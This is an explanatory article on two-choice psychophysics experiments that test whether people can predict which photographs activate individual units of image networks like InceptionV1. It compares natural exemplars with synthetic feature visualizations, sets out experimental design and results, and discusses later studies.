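# Two-choice experiments that measure how well people understand units in image models

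## What does it mean for a person to understand a unit?

Two-choice experiments test whether people can predict how a single component of an image-recognition network will respond to a picture. A participant looks at some images meant to explain the component, then at two new images, and picks the one they expect to produce the stronger response. Since 2020, researchers have used such tests to measure interpretability, or how well a person can understand what happens inside a network. The method combines earlier work on visualizing what the parts of a network respond to with psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception.

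### Units and activations

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements. *Deep Neural Networks* (Kriegeskorte, 2015), a review for vision scientists, calls these elements units to distinguish them from biological neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the last layer gives the right answers. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network will respond to, so people have to find out after training.

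In a convolutional neural network (CNN), a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a grid of outputs, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the matching pattern occurs. Most early work on this subject used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. This network was trained to sort photographs into categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and its layers have hundreds of channels each.

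A grid of numbers is awkward to ask people about. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, the first experiments of this kind, reduced it to a single number by averaging. If $r(x,y)$ is the channel's response at one position of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the activation for that image is

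$$a = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} r(x,y).$$

From here on, "unit" usually means one such channel and "activation" means this average.

Because a unit's activation is averaged over all positions, a small object that drives the channel hard in one corner can rank below a texture that drives it moderately across the whole picture. On a 14 by 14 grid, for example, a response of 19.6 at one position and zero everywhere else gives an activation of 0.1, the same as a response of 0.1 at all 196 positions. Borowski and colleagues also took the values before the step that turns negative numbers into zeros, so an image can push a unit's activation below zero.

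### Photographs and synthetic images

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs are called natural exemplars. The photographs that activate the unit least can also be informative.

The other common way is to generate an image that activates the unit strongly. Feature visualization starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 such steps for most of their images. Without constraints on the image, this method produces fine-grained static that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. To avoid this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted,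 rotated and rescaled the image slightly at random before each step, which suppresses patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position. Other researchers penalize fine detail or use a second network that has learned what natural images look like. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures, but they also make it harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the unit and how much from the constraint.

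If a unit's top photographs all show birds against the sky, a person cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to the birds or to the sky. A synthetic image made by optimization can help, because optimization adds only what raises the activation. Photographs, however, are varied and can be chosen to show moderate activations as well as extreme ones, whereas optimization tends to produce a single extreme picture.

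A single picture can mislead a viewer about what a unit detects. The plain feature visualization of unit 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several visualizations at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the unit were also consistent with fur, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur, which a viewer expecting dog heads would not have predicted.

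For some units there is no common element to find. Unit 55 in the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of content, and they are explicit that cats and cars share no hidden property to which the unit is really responding. Both methods struggle here. A handful of top photographs may all come from one of the groups, and if they come from several, the viewer will probably hunt for a link that does not exist. An optimized image may show one kind of content and omit the rest. Pressure towards variety can bring out the others, as it did for unit 55, but the same pressure sometimes introduces irrelevant details or blends things that belong apart. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks mix content in this way to save space: in one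 case they traced, InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer and then spreads the car signal over units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. (Much later work has turned from single units to sparse autoencoder features, directions in a layer's activations that are meant to stand for one concept each.)

### Pictures chosen by their authors

By 2015, published visualizations had provided persuasive evidence that units detect recognizable things, such as edges and curves in early layers and faces or cars in later ones. Kriegeskorte reproduced 20 of these pictures, four from each of five layers, but warned that no single image can characterize a unit deep in a network. If matching against a template were enough, vision would not need many layers. Kriegeskorte also warned that the units shown had been chosen because they fitted the expectation that units are interpretable, and that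 similar units "may be the exception rather than the rule".

Better sampling would, in principle, address the second warning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert partly addressed it by publishing visualizations of every channel in an appendix. But viewers still have to judge the visualizations for themselves, even when they can see all of them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking picture gives a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test in which researchers find what they already believed. In an example they borrow from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random static, but the image that optimization finds for it may be a plain grey square. The square looks nothing like the static that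 activates the neuron, and a viewer couldn't tell this from the square alone.

Their best evidence comes from a related technique, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reset all of a network's weights to random values and found that many saliency methods still gave nearly the same maps. Some maps also closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) gave people saliency maps for a system that answers questions about images, the maps did not help them predict its answers. These results show that an explanation can look right to experts for years and still give people little information about the model, though they don't show that feature visualizations fail in the same way. Leavitt and Morcos complain that many studies of methods meant for humans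 never ran a controlled experiment on humans.

One proposed standard for interpretability research is that evidence could prove its claims wrong. Researchers still argue over how to meet this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer causal methods come closer than earlier work did, but often lack the stable units and predictable effects that a real test would require.

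### Understanding as prediction

A test of whether a person understands a unit needs a question that the person could get wrong. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that most evaluations of interpretability relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed several tasks to replace it. In one of these, forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is mistaken. If a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", the correct answer is "wolf". On this view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict the model's output correctly.

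Doshi-Velez and Kim class this as a simplified task for ordinary people. It is cheaper than watching doctors use an explanation in real diagnoses, but also further from the practical outcomes that matter. They list as an open problem which features a simplified task must keep for its results to carry over to the real one, and this problem also applies to two-choice experiments.

Forward simulation has to be adapted for units. A person can predict the label a classifier will output, but a unit outputs a number on an arbitrary scale, and nobody can look at nine photographs and predict that a tenth will score 3.7. People can, however, judge which of two photographs would score higher. An explanation can also leak the answer, as when it reports the model's predicted probability for the case being tested. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by explaining one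 set of cases and testing people on another. Likewise, the reference images, which explain the unit, have to differ from the query images, about which the participant makes a prediction. Otherwise the task would measure only whether people can recognize a picture they have just seen.

### Why forced choice

A researcher could still ask for the prediction more simply by showing one photograph and asking, "Would this activate the unit strongly, yes or no?" Psychophysicists have long known the problems with such questions. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a participant sees 25 faces, is later shown them again, and correctly says yes to every one. A person who remembers nothing and says yes to everything would get the same perfect score. If the test also includes 25 new faces, the person who always says yes gets 50%.

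Even then, the score mixes how well participants tell old faces from new with how readily they say yes. Suppose one participant recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, while another recognizes 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. The first is right 84% of the time overall and the second 74%. But by d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, they tell old faces from new about equally well, and the second participant just says yes more readily. This problem would be worse with units, because "strongly" has no obvious meaning and each participant would have to invent one.

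A two-alternative forced-choice task shows both kinds of item together and asks which is which. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a teaching page on perception experiments, explains that the observer compares two internal impressions and reports the larger, without having to decide how strong an impression must be to count as a yes. Participants who find everything plausible therefore don't score higher for it. If the experimenter randomizes which side holds the right answer, someone who knows nothing about the unit will be right half the time on average, as will someone who always clicks on the left. The score therefore has a fixed chance baseline, whereas the question "does this visualization make sense to you?" has no baseline and no wrong answers.

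The two-choice design reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. People still develop habits, such as favouring the side that was right on the last trial, and these usually lower their accuracy. The percentage of correct answers is also open to interpretation, because, as Wixted points out, every measure of accuracy implies a theory of how people decide. Reading 75% as knowing half of the answers and guessing the rest assumes that people either know an answer or guess. In signal detection theory, an error can instead be a sincere judgement based on a noisy impression.

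Psychologists also use a task similar to the one for units, called match-to-sample, which *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) adapted for testing vision models. An observer sees a sample and then two alternatives, and chooses the one that matches the sample better. The experimenter may or may not say what counts as a match. In the experiments on units, the reference images serve as the sample, and the participant has to work out what they have in common.

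### What a correct prediction could mean

A high score would mean that the images let people predict which new pictures activate the unit more, at least for pictures like those in the test. That is one sense of understanding, and Borowski and colleagues describe forward simulation as only one way to measure how informative an explanation is.

A person can understand a unit without being able to name the feature it responds to. Participants may pick correctly from a resemblance that they could not put into words. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and could not say how they had done it. A person can also name a feature without being able to predict the unit's responses accurately. Kriegeskorte cautions that labels such as "eye detector" can make a unit sound more specific than it is, and someone could have confidently but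 wrongly called the fur unit a "dog head detector".

Knowing what a unit does for the network is different from knowing what activates it. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves. Four concern what activates the units: synthetic images, photographs, drawn curves, and photographs rotated until one unit's response fades and its neighbour's begins. The other three concern the wiring. The weights from earlier layers show a method for detecting curves, later units use the output to build circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. Participants in two-choice experiments do not see this wiring. Olah and colleagues would also rather judge claims about networks by the standard of natural science, where understanding a circuit means predicting what will change when someone edits its weights. They worry that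 much evaluation tests whether a method is useful instead of whether its findings are true.

A unit can be easy to predict yet matter little to the model. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a language model in which one neuron clearly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) disabled that neuron, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely changed.

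## How does the two-choice task work?

Each trial in Borowski and colleagues' experiments concerns a single unit of InceptionV1. In the standard layout, a participant sees twenty pictures on one screen. Nine minimal references, which activate the unit least, are on the left, and nine maximal references, which activate it strongly, are on the right. Two query photographs are in the centre, one from the top of the unit's range of activations and one from the bottom. In a talk about the work, Borowski and colleagues phrased the question as "Which of the two images at the center is also a strongly activating image?"

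In an easy trial, the pictures on the right might all show round things and the pictures on the left things with sharp corners. If the queries were a plate and a picket fence, the participant should choose the plate. Each query has three numbers next to it, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident", and the participant clicks one of the six to give both a choice and a confidence rating. The software records how long the answer took, but there is no time limit. After the click, a green frame appears around the photograph that strongly activates the unit.

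On their project page, Borowski and colleagues put the task more simply by asking which of the central images is more similar to those on the right. People can answer this without knowing anything about neural networks. For participants from outside the field, the first author described the maximal references as the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query would be another favourite.

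Participants can also use the minimal references to find the right answer by elimination. Someone who cannot tell what the right-hand pictures have in common may still notice that one query belongs with the pictures on the left, and pick the other. A few participants told the researchers that they had done this. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reprints a trial from a later experiment of this type in which the minimal references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, although it is hard to put into words what the maximal references share.

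### From 50,000 photographs to one trial

A researcher who picked the photographs by hand could make the task as easy or as hard as they liked. Borowski and colleagues used a fixed procedure instead. They started from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs that the network had not seen in training, and did the following for each unit:

1. Resize every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224, run it through the network and average the channel's responses to get one activation.
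2. Rank the photographs by activation.
3. Take the most extreme photographs at each end of the ranking. With nine references, one query and 20 different sets of images, this means $(9+1)\times 20 = 200$ photographs at the top and 200 at the bottom.
4. Split each group of 200 into ten bins of 20 by rank, so that the first bin holds the 20 most extreme photographs, the second bin the next 20, and so on.
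5. Deal out each bin at random, one photograph to each of the 20 sets. Every set then contains ten photographs from the top and ten from the bottom, one from each bin.
6. At each end, use the photograph from the most extreme bin as the query and the other nine as references.

When the references are synthetic, only the two queries come from the set. In either case, more than 99% of the photographs never appear in any trial for that unit.

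Dealing the photographs from bins keeps the sets comparable because each participant gets a similar mixture of ranks. If the first participant had instead received the ten top-ranked photographs and the twentieth those ranked 191 to 200, the first would probably have had clearer pictures to work with.

A trial needs only one set, but making 20 reduces how much the average depends on any single photograph, which can be unusually easy or misleading. It also provides new queries when participants judge the same unit several times with different kinds of references. If the queries were repeated, participants could remember the answer from the feedback. The drawback is more variation, since two people who answer a question about the same unit see different pictures.

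Borowski and colleagues took the queries from the most extreme bin because they wanted the clearest possible signal. Most photographs fall in the middle of a unit's range, where two pictures may differ only slightly in activation and for reasons a person could not see. When the two pictures come from opposite ends of the range, whatever activates the unit should be plainly present in one and absent from the other.

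The software did not quite follow this plan. In a footnote, the researchers report an indexing bug, because of which they used only 110 photographs where they had meant to use 200. The minimal query still came from the 20 least activating photographs, but the maximal query came from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the top 20. (These numbers are what one gets if the ten photographs in a set lie ten ranks apart instead of twenty.)

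The bug probably had little effect, since even the 110th of 50,000 photographs is in the top quarter of one percent. The correct query was supposed to be more extreme than the natural references beside it but was usually less extreme, which if anything should have made the trials slightly harder. The bug is also unlikely to explain much of the difference between natural and synthetic references. Although the natural references came from higher ranks than intended, the queries came from the same ranks in both conditions.

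### Aiming for the best possible performance

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to give a general impression of how helpful the references are, so they tested many units from across the network. They also wanted participants to do as well as possible, to approximate an upper bound on how much the references help.

Much of the design serves the second aim. The queries come from opposite extremes, participants can take as long as they like, and the first author explained the task to each of them in person and made sure they understood it. Each side has nine references because pilot participants preferred nine to four. Feedback from the green frame also helps, since it can teach participants which kinds of resemblance tend to matter. It cannot simply reveal a later answer, because each unit comes up only once with each kind of reference, apart from a few deliberate repeats.

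A score from this task therefore estimates how useful references are under very favourable conditions. The researchers warn that it may not carry over to a less favourable set-up, such as one with less extreme queries. This makes low scores easier to interpret than high ones. If people did badly even here, the references would be of little use for predicting the unit. A high score shows that the references are good enough for telling apart photographs from the two ends of the range, but they may not be good enough for finer distinctions.

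The upper bound is approximate because there are ways to raise scores further. The researchers mention tuning the visualization method to each layer and telling participants where in the network the unit is. The bound also applies to how much the references help with this task, which is different from how well people understand the unit. A participant who succeeds by elimination raises the score as much as one who has worked out what the unit detects.

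### Experiment I

Ten people took part in the first experiment, all familiar with convolutional networks but unaware of the study's purpose. They sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest, 60 cm from the screen.

InceptionV1 has nine layers, called modules, that each process their input along four parallel branches. Three branches use filters of different sizes, and the fourth first pools neighbouring values. Borowski and colleagues drew one unit at random from every branch of every module, 36 in total. They added nine units that they chose because they looked interpretable, one from the pooling branch of each module. Seven came from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and the researchers picked the other two themselves.

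Every participant judged all 45 units under three conditions: with synthetic references made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, with natural exemplars as references, and with no references. The no-reference condition is a control. If people could find the right photograph from the two queries alone, a high score in the other conditions would be weak evidence that the references helped. Natural exemplars were meant as a simple baseline that any more elaborate visualization should beat.

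Having the same people do every condition allows a direct comparison with few participants, but the order of the conditions can affect the results. The trials came in blocks, with no-reference trials at the beginning and end and natural and synthetic blocks alternating in between. The researchers varied the order from person to person so that natural references would not always come first. Participants could still have used what they learned about a unit in one block during later blocks, since the same 45 units appeared in every condition. Varying the order spreads this benefit over both kinds of reference but does not remove it.

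The researchers also rotated the sets of photographs across conditions. Participant $n$ saw the queries from set $n$ without references, set $n+1$ with natural references and set $n+2$ with synthetic references. Most sets therefore appeared in all three conditions, for different participants, so an unusually easy set could not favour one condition by much.

In addition to these 135 main trials, each participant did three other kinds of trial:

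- Practice trials let people get used to the task. They used different units from the main trials, so that nobody could learn about a test unit in advance.
- In catch trials, one of the queries was an exact copy of a reference image. Anyone who was paying attention should get these right, and a run of errors would have been a reason to discard a block. Participants missed only 2 of 180, and the researchers kept all the data. Spotting a duplicate takes no insight into the unit, so this result only shows that people were looking at the pictures.
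- At the end, participants repeated six of their earlier trials from each condition, to see whether they would give the same answers. They were highly consistent when they had references and moderately consistent when they had none.

The repeated trials are harder to interpret than the catch trials. Participants had already seen the correct answers, and many said afterwards that they remembered the trials. Accuracy rose most in the no-reference condition, where participants had little besides memory to guide them, so some of the consistency probably reflects recall. The appendix also gives conflicting descriptions of how the researchers chose these trials. In one passage the choice is random, and in another the trials are those with the three most confident and three least confident answers.

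### What participants scored

Participants chose the right photograph in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references, 92 ± 2% with natural references, and close to the 50% expected from guessing without references. (The ranges are two standard errors either side of the mean over participants.) For one person's 45 trials, that is about 37 correct answers with synthetic references and 41 with natural ones. Participants made fewer than half as many mistakes with natural references as with synthetic ones, and were also faster and more confident.

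People scored near chance without references, so the photographs alone gave them little information about the right answer. Almost all of the accuracy above 50% in the other two results therefore came from the references, and both kinds clearly helped.

In Experiment II, Borowski and colleagues varied how they presented the references and included people with no experience of neural networks. One condition used the same layout as Experiment I, with nine minimal and nine maximal references, so it serves as a replication.

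| | Experiment I | Experiment II, same layout |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 23 |
| Units | 45 | 80 |
| Main trials per person with each kind of reference | 45 | 20 |
| Correct with synthetic references | 82 ± 4% | 72 ± 4% |
| Correct with natural references | 92 ± 2% | 91 ± 3% |
| Correct without references | near 50% | not tested |

The score for natural references hardly changed, but the score for synthetic references fell by ten points. Several differences between the experiments might have contributed. Experiment II used only randomly chosen units. It covered five of the nine layers, including the lowest and the highest, which had been slightly harder in Experiment I. It also included lay participants, though they did about as well as the experts. None of these differences obviously explains why only the synthetic score dropped. One of the four groups of units in Experiment II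 consisted of 20 units from Experiment I, so the samples overlapped.

It seems that the advantage of natural references replicated but the 82% figure did not. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern online. The 260 crowdworkers they tested on units from a single branch scored 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones.

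### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that natural references have an unfair advantage over synthetic ones, because both the natural references and the queries are photographs that produce extreme activations in the unit. Synthetic images look very different from photographs, so participants have to work out how the two kinds of image relate before they can compare them.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural images, so these are the right images to test on. They add that if synthetic images isolated what a unit is sensitive to, as supporters of feature visualization often claim, those images should also help people predict the unit's response to photographs.

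This is a good answer to which pictures better help people predict responses to photographs, but a less convincing answer to which pictures represent the unit more faithfully. A synthetic image could show precisely what drives a unit and still score badly because people find it hard to recognize the same thing in a photograph. Two-choice scores depend on both the information in the reference images and how easily people can use it.

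Synthetic references also almost always activate the unit about ten times as strongly as natural ones, and the researchers could not remove this difference between the conditions. They tried stopping the optimization once a synthetic image activated the unit about as much as a photograph does, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. These images also looked no more like photographs, so matching the activations would not have made the comparison fairer in the way that matters most to a viewer.

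### Differences between layers

In Experiment I, accuracy was reasonably high in most layers and in all four branches, even though lower layers detect simpler things than higher ones. Participants usually did better with natural references than with synthetic ones. They did not know which layer a unit came from, so they had to work out from the references whether to look for a texture or an object.

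The researchers found no clear trend with depth when they looked at individual units. With both kinds of reference, only the lowest layer, mixed3a, and the highest, mixed5b, seemed slightly harder. The researchers had expected the synthetic images for lower layers to be easier to use because the features there are simple. They suspect the images were less helpful than expected because the optimization rewarded variety and used the same settings for every layer.

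Participants did only slightly better on the nine units hand-picked for their apparent interpretability than on the random ones. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference alone, but the researchers found a small effect when they combined both kinds (p = 0.035). This partly answers Kriegeskorte's worry that published units are unrepresentative, at least for the units and the task in this experiment. But with natural references participants were already right more than nine times out of ten, so easier units could not raise accuracy much. A harder task might separate the two groups of units more clearly.

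### Easy and difficult units

For some units, all ten participants chose correctly with both kinds of reference. Borowski and colleagues looked through the images for these units and usually found a clear contrast between object parts, such as dogs against humans or food against cats, or between shapes, such as round against angular. For units where at least eight participants chose correctly with both kinds, colour and texture also served as cues.

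The description "dogs against humans" covers what is at the bottom of the unit's range (the minimal references) as well as what is at the top. A unit can be easy in this task because its two extremes look very different, even if the exact feature at the top would be hard to identify.

The hardest unit with synthetic references was in layer mixed4d. Only four of ten participants were right about it, but nine of ten were right when the references were natural photographs. The hardest unit with natural references was in mixed5b, where four participants were right with photographs and nine with synthetic images. How hard a unit was to understand therefore depended partly on which kind of reference images people saw.

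The researchers attributed this mainly to variety among the references. When nine pictures have little in common, the participant does not know what to look for in the queries. The researchers also noticed difficulty with features that did not seem to match any familiar human concept, and with features that were very small parts of the picture, such as an eye.

The references can also be ambiguous. For one unit in mixed4a, the correct query was a photograph of a frog. The synthetic maximal references contained eyes and earthy colours, and the minimal ones contained eyes and limb-like shapes, so both fit a frog. Eight of ten participants still answered correctly with synthetic references, and nine with natural ones. For a unit in mixed3a, the natural references showed a clear contrast between horizontal and vertical stripes, while the lines in the synthetic references seemed to run in random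 directions. Accuracy differed less than one would expect from these images, with seven participants answering correctly with synthetic references and eight with natural ones.

These are the researchers' impressions after seeing the results, and ten answers per unit is not many. If every unit had been equally easy, with an accuracy of 92%, about 20 of the 45 would still have had perfect scores with natural references, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a unit is unusually easy. A score of four out of ten is stronger evidence of difficulty, because at 92% accuracy only about one unit in 24,000 would score that low. The mixed5b unit was therefore almost certainly harder than average with photographs. The evidence is weaker with synthetic references, because if all 45 units had an accuracy of 82%, at least one would score four or lower about 15% of the time. Each participant also saw different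 photographs, so a unit may seem difficult partly because a few of its pictures were difficult.

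## Which reference images help most?

The scores of 82% and 92% in Experiment I apply to one display, with nine images from each end of the unit's range. Borowski and colleagues note that publications often show a single maximal image, sometimes several, and only occasionally images from both ends. They therefore varied the display in Experiment II.

### One image or nine, one end or both

The 23 participants in Experiment II each saw four displays: one maximal image, nine maximal images, one image from each end, and nine images from each end. They judged a different set of 20 units with each display, using both photographs and synthetic images, which made 160 main trials per person. The researchers rotated the sets among the displays from person to person, so an easy set could not favour one display by much.

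With a single maximal image, participants chose correctly in 73 ± 4% of trials when it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% when it was synthetic. (The paper's abstract gives 65% for the synthetic image.) Showing more images and adding minimal references both tended to raise accuracy. With nine maximal and nine minimal images, accuracy reached 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Accuracy was higher with photographs in all four displays.

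A single photograph helped about as much as eighteen synthetic images. People who relied on a single synthetic image, the display closest to many published visualizations, were wrong more than a third of the time, even though the researchers had made the queries as easy as they could.

Photographs gained 18 points from the fuller display and synthetic images gained 8. Percentages understate this difference, because accuracy has less room to rise as it approaches 100%. Sensitivity does not have this ceiling. In a two-choice task,

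$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(p),$$

where $p$ is the proportion correct and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, sensitivity rose from 0.87 to 1.90 with photographs, but only from 0.51 to 0.82 with synthetic images.

One possible reason is that a single photograph is ambiguous. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so one of them could equally well suggest beaks, claws, greenery or blue sky. With nine photographs, a viewer can discard whatever appears in only some of them. A synthetic image is supposed to leave out irrelevant content, so viewers would have less to rule out by seeing more of them. If this were the full explanation, though,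 a single synthetic image should have been more useful than a single photograph, but it was less useful.

Borowski and colleagues also made the nine synthetic images differently from the single one. Whenever they generated several images for a unit, they added a penalty for similarity, which a single image doesn't need. If this penalty made each image harder to interpret, it would have cancelled some of the benefit of having more images.

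Minimal references, too, can narrow down what a unit might respond to. If a unit's maximal references all show round, brown things and its minimal references show brown things with corners, colour probably doesn't matter. But minimal references also help people eliminate the wrong answer, especially in this task, where the wrong answer comes from the bottom of the unit's range. They would help less with this if the wrong answer were an average photograph.

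Later studies used different reference images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel kept nine images from each end. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* drops the minimal references and gives participants one synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps that mark where in each photograph the feature is active. Participants always saw these three aids together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Accuracy with photographs varied by 18 points between displays in Experiment II, so when two studies use different displays, a difference in their results may come mostly from the displays rather than the units.

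### What photographs share with the queries

The reference photographs and the correct query photograph come from the same end of the same dataset ranking, so whatever tends to accompany the unit's feature in that dataset will tend to appear in both. In the feather example, the references would show birds, and the correct query very probably would too. A participant who wrongly concluded that the unit detects birds would still choose correctly.

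Synthetic images are meant to show what activates a unit without the things that usually appear alongside it. Participants in the two-choice task gain nothing from this, because those things also appear in the correct query image. If a unit responds to feathers, a synthetic image showing only feathers would leave out a useful clue.

If people mainly need explanations for natural images, as Borowski and colleagues argue, relying on birds is fine, because feathers in photographs usually belong to birds. But this argument doesn't establish how well people could predict the unit's response when only one of the two is present, as with a feather duster or a plucked chicken. Such cases matter to anyone who wants to know why a network made an unusual mistake, but the procedure for choosing queries includes them only by chance.

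In a 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two copies of one photograph with a different part hidden in each, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Both copies had the same subject and setting, so a general resemblance to the references was little help. Reference photographs no longer had an advantage in this task. Accuracy was between 66% and 68% with every kind of reference, including a mixture of photographs and synthetic images.

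This result fits the idea that photographs help in the standard task partly through overall resemblance, but is not strong evidence for it. Participants scored 60% in the occlusion task without references, and even the best references added only a few points. A real difference between photographs and synthetic images could easily have gone unnoticed in such a narrow range.

The researchers also checked whether participants might simply be matching objects by category, and found that the reference photographs seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query. But ImageNet has separate labels for dozens of bird species, so this only rules out matching by narrow category. A participant who saw nine different bird species could still look for a bird.

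### Strong activation and useful images

People predicted less well with synthetic references than with photographs, even though the synthetic images activate units far more strongly, so higher activation does not make an image a better explanation. Borowski and colleagues tried to match the photographs' activation by stopping the optimization early, but this leaves the image unfinished, and they got no usable images. A researcher can instead let the optimization finish under tighter constraints, as in MACO, a method that Fel, Boissin and colleagues developed in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average in ImageNet photographs and adjusts only how the waves line up, which prevents the fine-grained static that unconstrained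 optimization produces.

Fel and colleagues tested their method of generating images by removing parts of it. They made images for the output units of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. Each output unit stands for one ImageNet category. With the full method, the average activation was 5.1. Removing the random crops, the added noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised it to 11.7 but made the images less like real photographs of the category. In the older method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, removing the random transformations raised the activation from 3.2 to 12.4 and also made the images less realistic.

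How strongly a synthetic image activates a unit thus depends heavily on the constraints used to make the image, as well as on the unit. These measurements concern output units in a different network, so they don't show how large the effect would be for the channels in Experiment I. But they do suggest that the failure of early stopping is a weak reason to give up on matching activations. Tighter constraints might produce synthetic images that activate a unit no more strongly than photographs do and still show something recognizable, though Borowski and colleagues did not test this.

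### Tuning synthetic images for each unit

A fair test of synthetic references also needs a rule for making them. The images in Experiment I were made with settings that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had worked out for InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel wanted to compare nine networks and found that these settings did not transfer to other networks. The best values varied between networks and between layers, and in extreme cases between two units in the same layer, so any fixed values would have favoured some networks over others.

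Two settings mattered most: the number of optimization steps and the weight on diversity. *Feature Visualization* defines diversity by first computing a table of numbers for each image, called a Gram matrix. The entry for channels $i$ and $j$ in the layer is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} r_i(x,y)\, r_j(x,y),$$

where $r_i(x,y)$ is the response of channel $i$ at one position. The entry is large when the two channels respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together but not where, so two images with the same texture in different corners have similar tables. The diversity term adds up the similarities between the tables of different images and reverses the sign:

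$$C = -\sum_{k}\sum_{l \neq k} \cos\!\left(G^{(k)}, G^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two tables, each written as one list of numbers. In outline, the optimization maximizes the activations of all the images plus $\lambda C$. A larger weight $\lambda$ gives more varied images, but it makes high activations harder to reach, which changes how many steps the optimization needs.

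Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced both fixed settings with a procedure that they applied to each unit separately:

1. Find the highest and lowest activations that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Generate synthetic images without the diversity term and check that they are more extreme than the photographs.
3. Add the diversity term with a weight of 1, then 10, then 100 and so on, until the images no longer match the most extreme photographs.
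4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, halving the interval six times, and keep the largest weight that works.

If a weight of 100 works and 1,000 fails, for example, the search narrows the answer to a range of about 14. Each attempt runs for at least 2,500 steps. According to the paper's appendix, it then stops when the average size of the gradient, which measures how much the image can still improve, begins to rise from one stretch of steps to the next. According to the main text, stopping depends instead on the activation reached. Generating one batch of images took two to 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

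To handle the mismatch in strength, this procedure trades some of the surplus activation for variety rather than stopping the optimization early. The final images always activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph, and within that limit they are about as varied as the method can make them. In this respect, the synthetic references are comparable across networks.

They may not be equally helpful to people, however. Borowski and colleagues suspected that variety was one reason synthetic references were hard to use, and this procedure makes the references as varied as possible. The purpose was to show everything that a polysemantic unit responds to, which is reasonable for such a unit but could make a simpler one harder to understand. The first authors also judged by eye which settings were best when they concluded that fixed values would not work. Nobody tuned the weight to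 raise participants' accuracy, so the scores may underestimate what synthetic references could achieve.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left the two vision transformers out of the synthetic condition. The usual method gave incoherent images for these models. Ghiasi and colleagues had published a version that seemed to produce intelligible ones, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues thought this made the method little more than a random search for pictures that happen to activate the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again.

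Photographs also helped participants more than synthetic images in the other seven networks. One of these was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a network. Researchers had expected this training to make synthetic images clearer. Participants scored significantly higher with synthetic references for this network than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but they still did far better with photographs. The advantage of photographs therefore does not depend on InceptionV1 or on one set of tuning choices.

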